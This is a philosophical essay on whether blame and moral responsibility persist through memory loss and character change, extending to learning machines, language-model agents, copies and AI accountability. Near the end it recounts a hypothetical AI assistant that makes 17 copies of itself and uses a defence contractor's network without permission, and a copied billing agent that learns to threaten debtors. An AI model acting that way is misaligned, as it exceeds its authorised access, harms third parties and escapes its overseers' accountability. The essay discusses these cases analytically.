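d × f(c), where f(1) = 1 and f(0) = 0

Khoury and Matheson leave the shape of f open. If it were a straight line, the person who loses 1% of himself each day would be half as blameworthy after 69 days. A sudden moral awakening could instead make blameworthiness drop overnight. Charity work doesn't lower it unless the work reflects a real change. Since people can't change their beliefs and desires at will, Khoury and Matheson don't think wrongdoers could escape blame too easily.

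That reply would fail if a pill could remove both the memory of an act and the character trait behind it. A murderer who took the pill would be to blame for trying to escape what he deserved, but on this view he might no longer be to blame for the murder. Many people will find that hard to accept.

It is hard to explain Leon's loss of blameworthiness by saying that he is no longer the same person. If his identity ended at a definite moment, then a tiny change, perhaps the loss of a single trait, would have taken him from fully blameworthy to not blameworthy at all. Nor could his identity have faded gradually, because numerical identity either holds or doesn't. Khoury and Matheson reject the view that Leon remains blameworthy but that it would be wrong to blame him after so long. They argue that blaming him would be inaccurate as well as unkind, because it would attribute to him a flaw that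 he lacks.

Khoury and Matheson accept that a survivor of the massacre could reasonably blame Leon on the evidence she has, and that he might then owe her an explanation and an expression of regret. He might also owe compensation if he benefited from the massacre. This last reason hardly applies to the commuter, who gained only a seat on a bus. If he owes the woman anything for her wrist, it is because he broke it. They could allow that numerical identity is enough for a debt to persist even if it is not enough for blame, which would fit how people treat other debts, since a man who has forgotten a loan still has to repay it.

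### Guilt, forgiveness and the dead

Matheson's *Blameworthiness Is Terminable* (2024) defends a weaker claim with a more ordinary example. A woman steals something early in her life. She later apologises, compensates the victim, feels guilty and reforms so thoroughly that she would no longer consider stealing. The victim forgives her, and they reconcile. Matheson argues that she is now at least a little less blameworthy for the theft. He compares blame with fear. It makes sense to fear a bear with sharp claws and teeth, but not once it has lost everything that made it dangerous. His claim is compatible with the view that some atrocities are so bad that the people who commit them can never stop being blameworthy.

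Clarke, in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, gives three reasons to think that blameworthiness never ends. The first is that guilt never ends, since "I was guilty of that theft, but now I am not guilty of it" can't be true. If anyone who is guilty of an offence is to blame for it, then blameworthiness never ends either. This argument is valid, but someone who believes that blameworthiness can end could deny that a guilty person is always to blame. "Guilty" may mean only that a person did something wrong without an excuse, and whether resentment towards her would still be fitting may be a further question.

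His second reason is that forgiveness makes sense only if there is still something to forgive. Apology and reform are good reasons to forgive the thief, but if they have already ended her blameworthiness, the victim who forgives her is making a mistake. This is a serious problem for the view that reform removes blame completely, but less serious if reform removes only part of the blame, because the victim can then forgive the rest.

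Clarke's third reason is that we rightly blame the dead. Mao is to blame for the deaths from the Great Leap Forward, although he no longer has any attitudes. Matheson replies that we blame the dead as they were when alive. Clarke doesn't see how Hitler as he was could be to blame if Hitler isn't.

Matheson also asks what kind of blame could still fit the reformed thief. She has paid what she owed and is trustworthy again, so neither demands nor distrust would be appropriate. Clarke imagines an acquaintance who has never talked to the thief about the theft and can't carry on as though nothing had happened. Clarke thinks this person may fittingly hold the theft against her, since something remains unresolved between them. But the example suggests that the acquaintance needs a conversation, and it is hard to see why blame would still be fitting after they have had one.

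Fazeli rejects both positions in a dissertation on blameworthiness over time. He argues that a wrongdoer's blameworthiness shrinks when he receives the harm he deserves, and that it outlasts his death if he never receives that harm.

### The commuter a year later

The table applies each account to the commuter, who has lost both his memory of the shove and the impatience behind it.

| Account | What links him to the shove | Is he still responsible? |
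|---|---|---|
| Locke | Being able to be conscious of having done it | No |
| Butler and Reid | Being the same lasting substance | Yes |
| Psychological continuity | An unbroken chain of strong connections | Yes, if sameness of person is enough |
| Parfit's suggestion | How many direct connections remain | Yes, perhaps slightly less |
| Schechtman | The shove's place in the story of his life | Not clearly, since he can't yet tell that part |
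| Korsgaard | Carrying on the same life as an agent | Probably |
| Shoemaker | Ownership through attitudes that have lasted | Probably not |
| Khoury and Matheson | The relevant psychological connections | Less or not at all, depending on which connections count |
| Clarke | Having been guilty of it | Yes, as much as ever |
| Fazeli | Not yet having received the harm he deserves | Yes, unless he has received it |

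Parfit's suggestion and Shoemaker's give different results when a man loses one bad habit in a year but keeps nearly everything else. The commuter still has his friends, his job and his taste in music. If every connection counts, he is almost as blameworthy as before. Khoury and Matheson leave open whether every connection counts, but they mention Khoury's earlier proposal that only the attitudes involved in the act should. That seems right, since the commuter's taste in music had nothing to do with the shove. The proposal also makes reform matter much sooner than in a case like Leon's, where everything has changed.

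Suppose the commuter has forgotten the shove but is as impatient as ever and would push her again. Locke excuses him, but he still seems clearly blameworthy. Now suppose instead that he remembers the shove vividly but has reformed. Locke holds him fully accountable, while Khoury's proposal makes him less blameworthy, and most people would probably go easier on him. In both cases, his disposition seems to matter more than his memory. So the learning that changed his disposition affects how much blame he deserves now, but not how much he deserved when he shoved her.

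### A prisoner who could not remember his crime

In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a state may execute someone who has forgotten his crime. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in 1985, and an Alabama court sentenced him to death. He later had several strokes, developed vascular dementia and said he could no longer remember the killing. The US Constitution's Eighth Amendment forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and earlier decisions had held that this rules out executing a prisoner who can't rationally understand why the state wants to put him to death.

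By five votes to three, the Court ruled that loss of memory alone does not prevent an execution. The test is understanding, and people can understand events they don't remember, such as the Civil War. If your mother tells you that your school sent you home on your first day for hitting a classmate, you can follow the story. But dementia can destroy understanding, for example by making a prisoner forget each explanation as soon as he hears it, and then the state may not execute him. The Court sent the case back to Alabama to find out whether Madison understood. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Madison v. Alabama*, he died in prison in February 2020, aged 69.

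The ruling counts against Locke's view that courts punish people for crimes they have forgotten because the courts can't tell whether the forgetting is real. The Court considered a prisoner whose amnesia was real and still found no bar to punishing him. But Madison's own lawyers had by then conceded this point, so no one argued the other side. The Court was also deciding whether he was fit for execution, and took his guilt for granted. The decision leaves open whether someone who understands his crime but has lost the character behind it deserves less blame.

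### How people judge someone who has changed

Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied which changes make someone seem like a different person. *The Essential Moral Self* (2014) reports five experiments in which people treated moral traits as more essential to identity than any other part of the mind, including memory, which also mattered. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), they surveyed 248 people with a family member who had one of three diseases. Patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, seemed to have changed the most. Those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement, seemed to have changed the least, and those with Alzheimer's disease were in between. In the statistical analysis, moral change was the main reason a patient no longer seemed the same person, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

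In *Statutes of Limitations and Personal Identity* (2018), Christian Mott found that people think punishment and moral criticism become less appropriate as time passes after an offence, partly because the offender seems less connected to the person who committed it. In *Parole and the Moral Self* (2019), Javier Gomez-Lavin and Jesse Prinz found that people held an offender less responsible for a past crime if his moral values had changed. Both results fit the idea that blame depends on which of the offender's traits have survived, and they suggest that moral traits matter more than others.

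Kevin Tobia's *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015) complicates this. Tobia gave people versions of the story of a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. They were more inclined to say he was no longer the same person if he had changed from kind to cruel than from cruel to kind. If blame simply followed these judgements, a wrongdoer who became worse would escape more blame for past wrongs than one who reformed, which is surely wrong.

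One explanation might be that the two changes differ in more than direction. A commentary in The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* draws on Aristotle, who thought people acquire virtues only by practice. Someone can behave badly either because he has practised a vice or because he has lost control of his desires. A kind man who becomes cruel after an injury may therefore have lost his old character without acquiring a new one.

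How we interpret these results also depends on what people mean when they say that someone is not the same person. A woman who says this about her husband with dementia may still visit him as her husband. She probably means that his character has changed, not that he is numerically someone else. If participants in these experiments meant the same thing, we can learn little about numerical identity from their answers. But the answers do suggest that people consider changes in an offender's character when they judge whether he still deserves blame.

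## What responsibility requires beyond an action being the agent's own

When the cat sits down on the keyboard, the action is its own and comes from what it has learned, but the cat is not to blame for it. The first three steps from memory to responsibility can therefore succeed while the fourth fails, and we need to know what the commuter has that the cat lacks.

### What Müller and Briegel leave out

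Müller and Briegel look for a kind of attribution between merely naming a cause and assessing someone morally. To assess someone morally is traditionally to assume that he can consciously reflect on himself, which as far as we know only humans can do. They propose four criteria for agency of the kind in between:

1. The agent makes a causal difference to what happens.
2. It can respond to the same situation in more than one way.
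3. It is flexible and adaptive, so it can get round an obstacle now and learn from the result later.
4. Its behaviour makes sense for it. Acting on its own considerations is enough for this, provided that experience develops them in a meaningful way.

They deliberately leave out intention, rationality, the will, and right and wrong. They don't deny that a cat might have intentions, but they avoid the word because many philosophers treat intentions as what we judge morally. They say moral attribution presupposes agency and is more complex than agency, and they take no position on whether indeterminism makes moral attribution harder to justify.

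A swimming lesson is a clear human example of agency without moral assessment. A pupil's bad kick may be the result of years of practice. The kick is her own, and she can control it and unlearn it, but the trainer who corrects it has no reason to resent her for it.

Some philosophers have thought that being able to learn from such feedback is nearly all that responsibility requires. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that the responsible person is the one whose motives punishment or reward can usefully change. Taken at face value, this would make the cat responsible for sitting on the keyboard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility also cites R. Jay Wallace's objection that blame is directed at a person for a past wrong, while a policy of improving behaviour is concerned with anyone it might influence, whether or not they did anything.

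### Kinds of responsibility

In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that an action is attributable to someone in Watson's sense if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if others can fairly impose sanctions on her because of it. Watson's attributability requires more than attribution does for Müller and Briegel. If a passenger absent-mindedly steps on your toes, he did it, but the action may not express his values.

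Watson thought people could be responsible in one way without the other. If someone grew up in conditions that made it overwhelmingly hard to respect other people, his cruelty may still show what he values, but it may be unfair to hold him as accountable for it as anyone else.

Shoemaker (2011) added a third kind of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* and developed the theory in his 2015 book *Responsibility From the Margins*. Talbert (2016) sets out what each kind requires in his review of the book. A learned history contributes something different to each kind.

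**Attributability** concerns an agent's character, meaning what she values and cares about, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. History can contribute most to this kind of responsibility, since people come to care about things largely by living with them. *Worthy of Praise* argues that praise, too, belongs mainly with attributability. But an agent can learn preferences without developing such a character, and animals and very young children may lack one.

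**Answerability** concerns an agent's judgement. She must be able to answer "Why did you do this instead of that?", which requires being able to see what counted in favour of the alternative. Müller and Briegel defended the cat by arguing that we can explain what it did without explaining why it did that rather than something else. Shoemaker's question also contrasts the action with an alternative, but it calls for a justification, not a cause. Alice, who told the truth, can answer it if she can say why that seemed better to her than lying, even if nothing settled in advance that she would do it. The cat in the model can't answer it, because its considerations come up one at a time and it acts on one without ever comparing it with another.

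**Accountability** concerns an agent's regard for others, and the fitting responses are anger and gratitude. It requires some empathy, which may mean treating another person's point of view as a source of reasons or feeling what she feels. Children learn much of this from people who tell them how others feel. Rewards alone don't necessarily teach it. The cat, for example, has learned that interrupting the typing brings attention, but not that the typing matters to its owner.

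Real people can have one of the last two without the other. Shoemaker suggests that an adult with a mild intellectual disability may be a poor judge of what to do but fully able to feel what she has done to someone. It would then be fair to be angry with her but not to criticise her judgement.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies to Shoemaker that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Shoemaker had contrasted two stories about a married couple. In the first, George ignores Martha's hints and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, and she is privately disappointed. In the second, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks Martha holds George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith says George is answerable in both, and that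 the affairs are simply worse. Nothing about George would change if Martha finally lost her temper about the carnations.

Smith also thinks that judgements of character presuppose answerability. We might call a man a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital, but we would take it back if we learned that he has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Luvisotto's *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs* defends attributability as a genuine kind of responsibility, at least for beliefs. Smith is persuasive about George, who has the same abilities in both stories. But we can't infer from George's case what to say about agents whose abilities differ, as the cat's and the commuter's do.

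### Resentment and the demand for goodwill

In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1963) approached responsibility through the feelings people have when others treat them well or badly. If someone steps on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. P. F. Strawson concluded that we demand some degree of goodwill from one another and resent its absence.

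P. F. Strawson distinguished two ways of defusing resentment. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" are *excuses*. They show that the injury was consistent with goodwill, and they leave the agent as responsible in general as anyone else. "He's only a child" is an *exemption*. It suggests that we can't demand goodwill from the agent as we ordinarily would. Strawson said that we then take an "objective attitude" and see the agent as someone to manage, cure or train.

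This contrast looks too simple in the case of the cat. Teaching the cat to stay off the keyboard treats it as an agent in a way that brushing it does not. A trainer can therefore recognise that an action was the agent's own without making any moral demand.

Several of P. F. Strawson's successors explain exemptions by asking what blame is for. Watson argues that it makes sense to address a demand only to someone who can understand it. McKenna compares blame to a conversation. One person does something that shows her attitude to another, the other blames her, and she replies with an explanation or an apology. Someone who can't understand moral criticism can't give that reply. McKenna doubts that she can even begin the conversation, because her actions may not express the kind of attitude that blame responds to.

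Talbert objects that people also blame the dead, and committed Mafiosi who will never listen. He suggests that some anger is a response to another intelligent being's unjustifiable cruelty, not an attempt to get a reply. A defender of the conversational view can answer that the Mafioso could understand the blame even if he won't listen, and that the dead once could have understood it. But it seems odd to tell a torturer's victim that her anger is out of place because the torturer wouldn't see the point of it.

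### Reasons, control and awareness

Even on the conversational view, the commuter must also have been able to act on good reasons when he shoved. Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control requires both that the mechanism be the agent's own and that it be sensitive to reasons, some of them moral, in an intelligible pattern. For example, if a walking stick would make the commuter hold back, a pair of crutches should too.

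The most basic projective simulation agent has no such pattern. Suppose rewards have taught it to wait for passengers with walking sticks. The first time it sees crutches, the connections from this new input all have a weight of 1, so the agent shoves or waits at random. Wildcard clips would help if the two inputs shared a feature the agent could detect. But even an agent that always waited might be responding only to the reward, not to the fact that the other passenger could fall.

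History can reduce control as well as increase it. After months of success, the commuter may shove before he thinks. Müller and Briegel distinguish this acquired rigidity from a reflex because it grew out of actions that were not rigid. They also point out that we often imagine an ideal moral agent as someone who reliably does the right thing. A fixed response therefore doesn't automatically excuse the agent. It matters more whether he can still stop himself, or could have kept the habit from forming.

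Responsibility also seems to require some awareness of what one is doing. If a woman flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect, she is probably not to blame for it. Negligence is a harder case. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2010) mentions a host who fails to salt his icy path before a party, and a guest falls. He may never have thought about the ice, but we still blame him if he should have. His past is evidence here, because he has less excuse for not thinking of the ice if someone slipped on the same path last winter. An agent with no understanding of danger to others might learn from a fall to avoid the path, but that lesson would give it no reason to salt the path for its guests.

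### JoJo

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) argued against theories like Frankfurt's using the case of JoJo, a dictator's son who sends people to torture chambers on a whim. The case shows that a learned character can lack something responsibility requires. Nobody forces JoJo to do anything, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he emphatically answers yes. His actions fit his desires, and his desires fit the ideals he learned over years at his father's side.

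Wolf thought JoJo lacked sanity, in a special sense adapted from a legal test. A sane person can know what he is doing and can tell right from wrong. JoJo's upbringing left him unable to see that torturing people is wrong, so Wolf doubted that he was responsible for it. She likewise thought that some Nazis and slaveholders were not fully responsible if they could not help sharing the mistaken values of their societies.

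JoJo's case supports historicism less than it seems to. If JoJo's childhood excuses him, it does so only because of the inability it left him with. Wolf's reasoning would also excuse an exact duplicate of JoJo created by lightning, who would have the same inability, so a present-state theorist can accept everything she says about JoJo.

Faraci and Shoemaker tested her intuition on 90 students, each of whom read one of three stories and rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. The average was 5.8 when the story left out his childhood and 4.77 when it described his upbringing in a country cut off from the outside world. A third version added a year abroad at age 21, during which JoJo saw leaders treat their people with respect. Faraci and Shoemaker expected this to increase the blame, but the average was 4.93, too close to 4.77 to count as a difference. With only 30 students in each group,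 the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Most of these students did not share Wolf's verdict, but they may not have believed in the inability it depends on. When Faraci and Shoemaker had discussed JoJo in class, students found it very hard to accept that he could not recognise torture as wrong. Faraci and Shoemaker argue that JoJo may not know what others know, which is different from being unable to know it. We can blame someone for ignorance if he had chances to learn better.

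Other philosophers would blame JoJo even if he couldn't learn better. *Attributionists* such as T. M. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert hold that an action is blameworthy if it reflects an objectionable attitude that is the agent's own. JoJo treats his subjects' agony as no reason to stop. That is a judgement about them, and they can protest against it whatever his childhood was like. Wolf's allies reply that someone who can't grasp a moral demand can fail to respect people, but can't show them the contempt that comes from knowingly ignoring that demand.

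This dispute depends largely on what resentment involves. If it involves only the thought that JoJo acted with ill will towards his victims, resenting him is entirely fitting. Jada Strabbing argues that it also includes the thought that he could have acted with a better will, and Gideon Rosen argues that it also includes the thought that he deserves to suffer. On either account, resenting JoJo may be a mistake. His victims' anger doesn't seem to depend on any view about what he was able to do, but punishing him because he should have known better does.

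### A cat, a child and an adult with a bad habit

Suppose the cat has learned that sitting on the keyboard gets attention. A three-year-old has learned that pulling the cat's tail makes it yowl, which she finds funny. The commuter has shoved so often that he now does it without thinking. Experience has shaped all three, and each action is the agent's own.

| | Cat | Child | Commuter |
|---|---|---|---|
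| Can the agent say why it did this instead of something else? | No | A little | Yes |
| Can it see the effect on someone else as a reason to stop? | Apparently not | With help | Yes |
| What can others fairly ask? | Nothing, though they can train it | To listen, say sorry and try to be gentle | An explanation, an apology and an effort to change |

The child is somewhere between the cat and an adult, and adults often speak to her as if she were further along than she is. She may only half understand a reason like "That hurts her", but hearing such reasons helps her learn to understand them. Manuel Vargas justifies practices of praise and blame partly on the grounds that they help people develop and exercise moral agency. That gives a parent a good reason to scold the child gently, without implying that she deserves what an adult would deserve. This reason doesn't apply to the cat, whose owner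 only wants to keep it off the keyboard.

On Smith's view, the commuter can be responsible for shoving people this morning even if he didn't decide to, because what people fail to notice often reflects what they think important. If he has pushed past people for months without noticing whether he hurt them, he evidently gives their safety little weight. Müller and Briegel also observe that we expect people to take precautions against harming others by accident. Even if the commuter can't stop himself once the doors open, he can stand further back or catch an earlier bus. The swimmer's kick is just as much a habit, but it hurts nobody, so her trainer can ask her to change it without asking her to apologise.

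### Learning that shoving works and learning that it hurts

An agent can have a long and coherent learned history without being responsible for what it does. The commuter learned in a few months that shoving gets him a seat, and that history helps to make the shove his own. He had already learned that people get hurt when they fall, that this is a reason not to push them, and that they may ask him to explain himself if he does. He needed those earlier lessons to become a fair target of blame. The cat has learned only which actions work. JoJo learned a whole system of values, but his upbringing may have kept him from learning why other people's suffering matters.

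It is less clear whether responsibility requires such a history at all. No human is born able to compare reasons or understand a complaint, so in practice everyone who is responsible has had to learn. But these conditions concern what an agent can do and understand, not how it came to be that way. Unless Davidson was right that thought itself requires a past, Suzie Instant could meet all of them in her first minute. Learning would then be necessary for responsibility much as practice is necessary for playing the violin, in that everyone needs it to gain the ability, but someone who woke up with the ability would still really be playing.

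## Learning machines: the maker's share, copying and resetting

Müller and Briegel's model agent is a computer program, so what their argument implies about attribution should apply to machines. But machines also have makers, who perhaps should answer for what the machines do. Machines can also gain abilities without learning them. A person has to practise to play the violin, but a computer can copy a file and gain in seconds an ability that another computer took months to learn.

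### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning upsets the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, we hold the operator responsible for what happens, and if it doesn't, we hold the manufacturer responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame unless the candle exploded.

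Matthias then imagined a Mars rover that learns. It stores pictures of the ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. Suppose it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that his method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias thought we could not justly blame either of them.

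Matthias also thought mistakes of this kind were unavoidable. A lift that learns by trial and error while people are using it must sometimes try things that turn out badly, such as leaving an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. As these machines learn, control passes from the programmer to the machine and its surroundings. Society must either give up learning machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*, a growing class of harms for which we can't justly hold anyone responsible.

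Matthias attributed the rover's mistake to the rover but did not say that the rover was to blame. He noted that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. A maker's loss of control doesn't make a machine responsible, because sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias gave the example of an ordinary remote-controlled rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm while its operator waits 20 minutes for each signal. Unpredictability doesn't make a machine responsible either. The maker of a defender that moves at random can't predict its next move, but the defender doesn't control that move. Even if Räz is right that a learner can take over some control from its designers, the learning rover can't understand a complaint or see why anyone would mind its loss.

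### What makers can still answer for

Makers may also keep more responsibility than Matthias thought, because they can know a risk without being able to predict a particular action. Suppose a company sells 1,000 trained defenders, each with a weight of 10 on the right move and 1 on the wrong one, and a wrong move injures someone. The company should expect about 91 of them to make the wrong move in the next round, even though it can't predict which ones. It can answer for choosing to sell machines with that failure rate, much as a host can answer for leaving his path icy. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they don't guarantee that any given machine will work, though he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings. The remaining responsibility gap covers harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or that came from a risk worth taking.

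The philosopher Sven Nyholm keeps people responsible in another way. He argues that we should see what these machines do as part of a collaboration that people start, supervise and manage. This fits a self-driving car that goes where its owner tells it, but it applies less well to List's (2024) example of a military drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List uses the drone to argue that some systems could take initiatives of their own. But someone still sent the drone and decided how closely to supervise it.

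Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026) that Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. His warning leaves open whether a machine could be responsible. Two parties can be fully to blame for the same harm, so a responsible machine would not automatically excuse its maker. But a company would have an obvious interest in blaming its product, and the product could not pay compensation unless the law let it own property.

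### The case for agency and free will in AI systems

If Butlin is right that only learning from rewards produces agents, whether a language model is an agent depends on how developers trained it. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text, and that training alone would probably not make it an agent. But Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, report that developers have since used reinforcement learning to build reasoning and tool use into the models themselves. Models trained this way are more likely to count as agents.

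List's test for free will doesn't depend on training. It has three conditions:

1. The system acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of something like beliefs and desires.
2. It has alternatives to choose from.
3. Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a system meets the conditions for free will by asking how we can best explain its behaviour. If we can't explain it well without treating the system as an agent that makes choices, we have good reason to say it has free will. A deterministic program can pass this test, because a description of every logic gate may leave only one possible next step while a description of the system's goals and beliefs leaves several, and List thinks the second description is the relevant one.

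A chess program fails the test because we can explain it equally well as a rule that turns each position into the next. A basic defender in the invasion game seems to fail for the same reason, since a short formula gives the odds of each move. One might object that a system's free will shouldn't depend on how hard the system is for us to explain. List can reply that a successful explanation is only evidence of what the system can do, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists.

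None of List's three conditions for free will concerns the agent's past. List also denies that free will requires control over everything that shaped one's character, a requirement close to Galen Strawson's. An exact copy of an agent would therefore have as much free will as the original, even if only the original had learned anything.

Frank Martela applied this approach to agents built on language models. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that two such agents, Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and a fictional drone, met all three conditions. A summary in Neuroscience News adds that moral accountability may shift from developers to AI agents. That doesn't follow from List's conditions, because he considers free will necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. In his view, a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought.

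*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises List for conflating functional and conscious autonomy, and warns that people may use algorithms to evade responsibility. It cites a 2015 study by Shepherd in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. List treats consciousness as a separate question, and a study of what people assume about free will doesn't show that he is wrong.

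### Where a language-model agent keeps its past

In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) argue that a language model has no moral history. The model is *stateless*, meaning it handles each request afresh, using the same weights and whatever text comes with the request. If it gave someone harmful advice yesterday, it has no record of this today unless other software supplies one, and a promise not to do so again wouldn't commit it to anything.

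This is a strong point about a model on its own, but an agent consists of more than a model. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent as a model inside a lasting loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting, which accumulates a record as it runs. Such an agent can keep its past in three main places:

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts |
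|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | What the model learned from text, examples and rewards | Until developers train the model again |
| Current context | The conversation or task so far | Usually until the session ends |
| External memory | Notes, records and skills saved from earlier tasks | Until someone deletes or replaces them |

Most of the agent's abilities are stored in its weights, which it shares with every other agent that runs on the same model. The training might belong to none of these agents, since it took place before any of them started work, or to all of them, as two copies of a trained defender both have some claim to its training. Either way, the weights don't give any one agent a history that sets it apart.

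External memory is a better candidate for the agent's own learning. Hu and colleagues describe how an agent forms memories from what happens, revises them by merging or discarding entries, and retrieves some of them when it has to act. For example, an agent might note that a customer dislikes phone calls, and email her the next time. The note affects what the agent does, although the weights stay the same.

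It seems fair to call this the agent's own learning, because its experience explains the email better than its makers' foresight does. Räz might object that this is only a fixed mechanism looking things up, like the defender he dismissed as a database. But that defender's designers had foreseen every history it could have, and nobody foresaw this customer. What the agent picks up in its current context also seems to count as its own learning, though it usually lasts only for a session.

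A language-model agent would mostly store the commuter's two lessons, that shoving works and that it hurts people, in different places. Its external memory records what works for a particular customer or task, while any understanding it has of why people mind being hurt comes mostly from its weights. Wiping the memory would therefore remove the history that is most clearly the agent's own, but leave most of the abilities that responsibility would require.

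Bertina and Shakeri accept that a model's behaviour has another kind of history, made up of training data, design decisions and company policies. Institutions control this history, and outsiders find it hard to trace. Bertina and Shakeri conclude that any serious account of responsibility must cover the developers, product designers, data controllers and operators. That seems right even for an agent with a lasting memory, because people choose what the agent may save and who can change its memory.

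### Restoring and rerunning an agent

Van Inwagen needed God to replay Alice's decision, but an engineer can save a software agent just before it acts, restore it and run it 1,000 times. Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same input can lead to different outputs. If the engineer restores the agent's memory but lets the random numbers vary, she gets a range of actions, as in van Inwagen's story, although he held everything fixed. If she also restores the random number generator and everything else that affects the computation, a deterministic program will do the same thing every time.

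It is hard to make a commercial model repeat itself exactly. In *The Situated Identity Test*, He and Yu (2026) set two models to always choose the most likely word, but warned that results might still vary on the providers' machines. They also do not treat a fixed random seed as proof that a model will repeat itself.

Reruns therefore can't show whether an open future is compatible with free action, but they are more useful for judging makers. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one of every 1,000 runs of a situation. A company that runs the situation 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing the harm at least once, and a 95% chance with 3,000 runs. A company that could easily have run such a test and didn't can hardly excuse itself by calling the agent unpredictable. Matthias's argument is stronger when the harm depends on something outside the saved state, such as a kind of customer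 nobody thought to include.

Suppose the company responds to a harmful act by restoring the agent to a copy saved just before it. The restored agent has no record of the act but still has the dispositions that led to it, and may repeat it in the same situation. The agent is like a commuter who has forgotten the shove but is as impatient as ever. Retraining the agent while keeping the record would be much closer to reform.

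### Copies and the problem of counting

When someone copies an agent, both copies have the same past up to the split. For example, a firm might copy a billing agent that has learned to send polite reminders, so that a second office can use it. If one copy later learns to threaten people because threats bring in money faster, only that copy has this in its past. If the original learned it before the split, both copies have it, and the firm needs to correct both.

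Real cases may be harder to sort out. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a hypothetical case set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents that looked for connections no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change. The original assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as 18, not including the other companies' agents.

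Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin* identification, which connects each action to a person who should answer for it, from *thick* identification, which separates the AI agents from one another so that a penalty reaches the one whose behaviour needs to change. They propose doing both with an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and would authorise its actions with a digital certificate. The AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because any other system might waste the company's money and computing power. Badly organised A-corps would eventually run out of these resources.

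This kind of identity differs from historical identity. Two copies with the same past could belong to different A-corps if their goals diverged, and a newly built system could join one if it shared the managers' goals. Arbel and colleagues need units that respond to penalties, so they have little reason to ask how a system came to have its goals.

They say that their case for penalties is purely pragmatic and doesn't require AI systems to be conscious. An A-corp could therefore be liable for damage even if nobody thought it deserved blame. Its owners would remain identifiable and could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. That partly meets Pope Leo's concern, although an owner could still argue in each case that the harm was beyond his control. The certificate also works best for contracts and payments, because an agent that breaks into a network has no reason to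 present one.

### Edited memories and the Situated Identity Test

Beth's brainwashing is science fiction, but anyone with access to an agent's external memory can add a false record or delete a true one. They can also give the whole file to another system, which will then have records of things it never did. A present-state theorist will ask only what the resulting agent can do, while a historicist will want to know who wrote each entry, which the agent's behaviour may not reveal.

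The Situated Identity Test, designed by He and Yu, checks whether an agent's answers fit one particular history, including what someone with that history wouldn't know. It uses pairs of invented lives that share a public profile. In their example, both versions of Mara are 30-year-old software engineers from Montana. One built robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia, while the other worked in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. The tester asks where Mara found the best matcha when she lived in Japan. The first Mara should say that she never lived there, even if the underlying model can produce many facts about Kyoto.

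He and Yu prove that a profile alone can't be enough. Suppose m lives fit the same profile, and no answer is right for more than one of them. An agent that sees only the profile has the same chance of giving any particular answer, whichever life it is supposed to have. If p₁ is its chance of giving an answer that fits the first life, p₂ the second, and so on, then

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ ≤ 1

so its average success is at most 1/m. With two lives, it can't do better than 50%. The same reasoning applies to the trained defender whose four weights fit 184,756 different orders of arrows. If it had to name the order from its weights alone, it would be right, on average over those orders, at most once in 184,756 tries.

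The full test is meant to have 25 pairs of lives and about 10,000 questions. The published results come from a pilot with only two pairs and 22 questions. He and Yu tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on it in nine set-ups. Ten of the questions tested whether the model could answer as the right person. Both models scored 0% when given only a profile, and between 87.5% and 100% when given a history or relevant parts of it.

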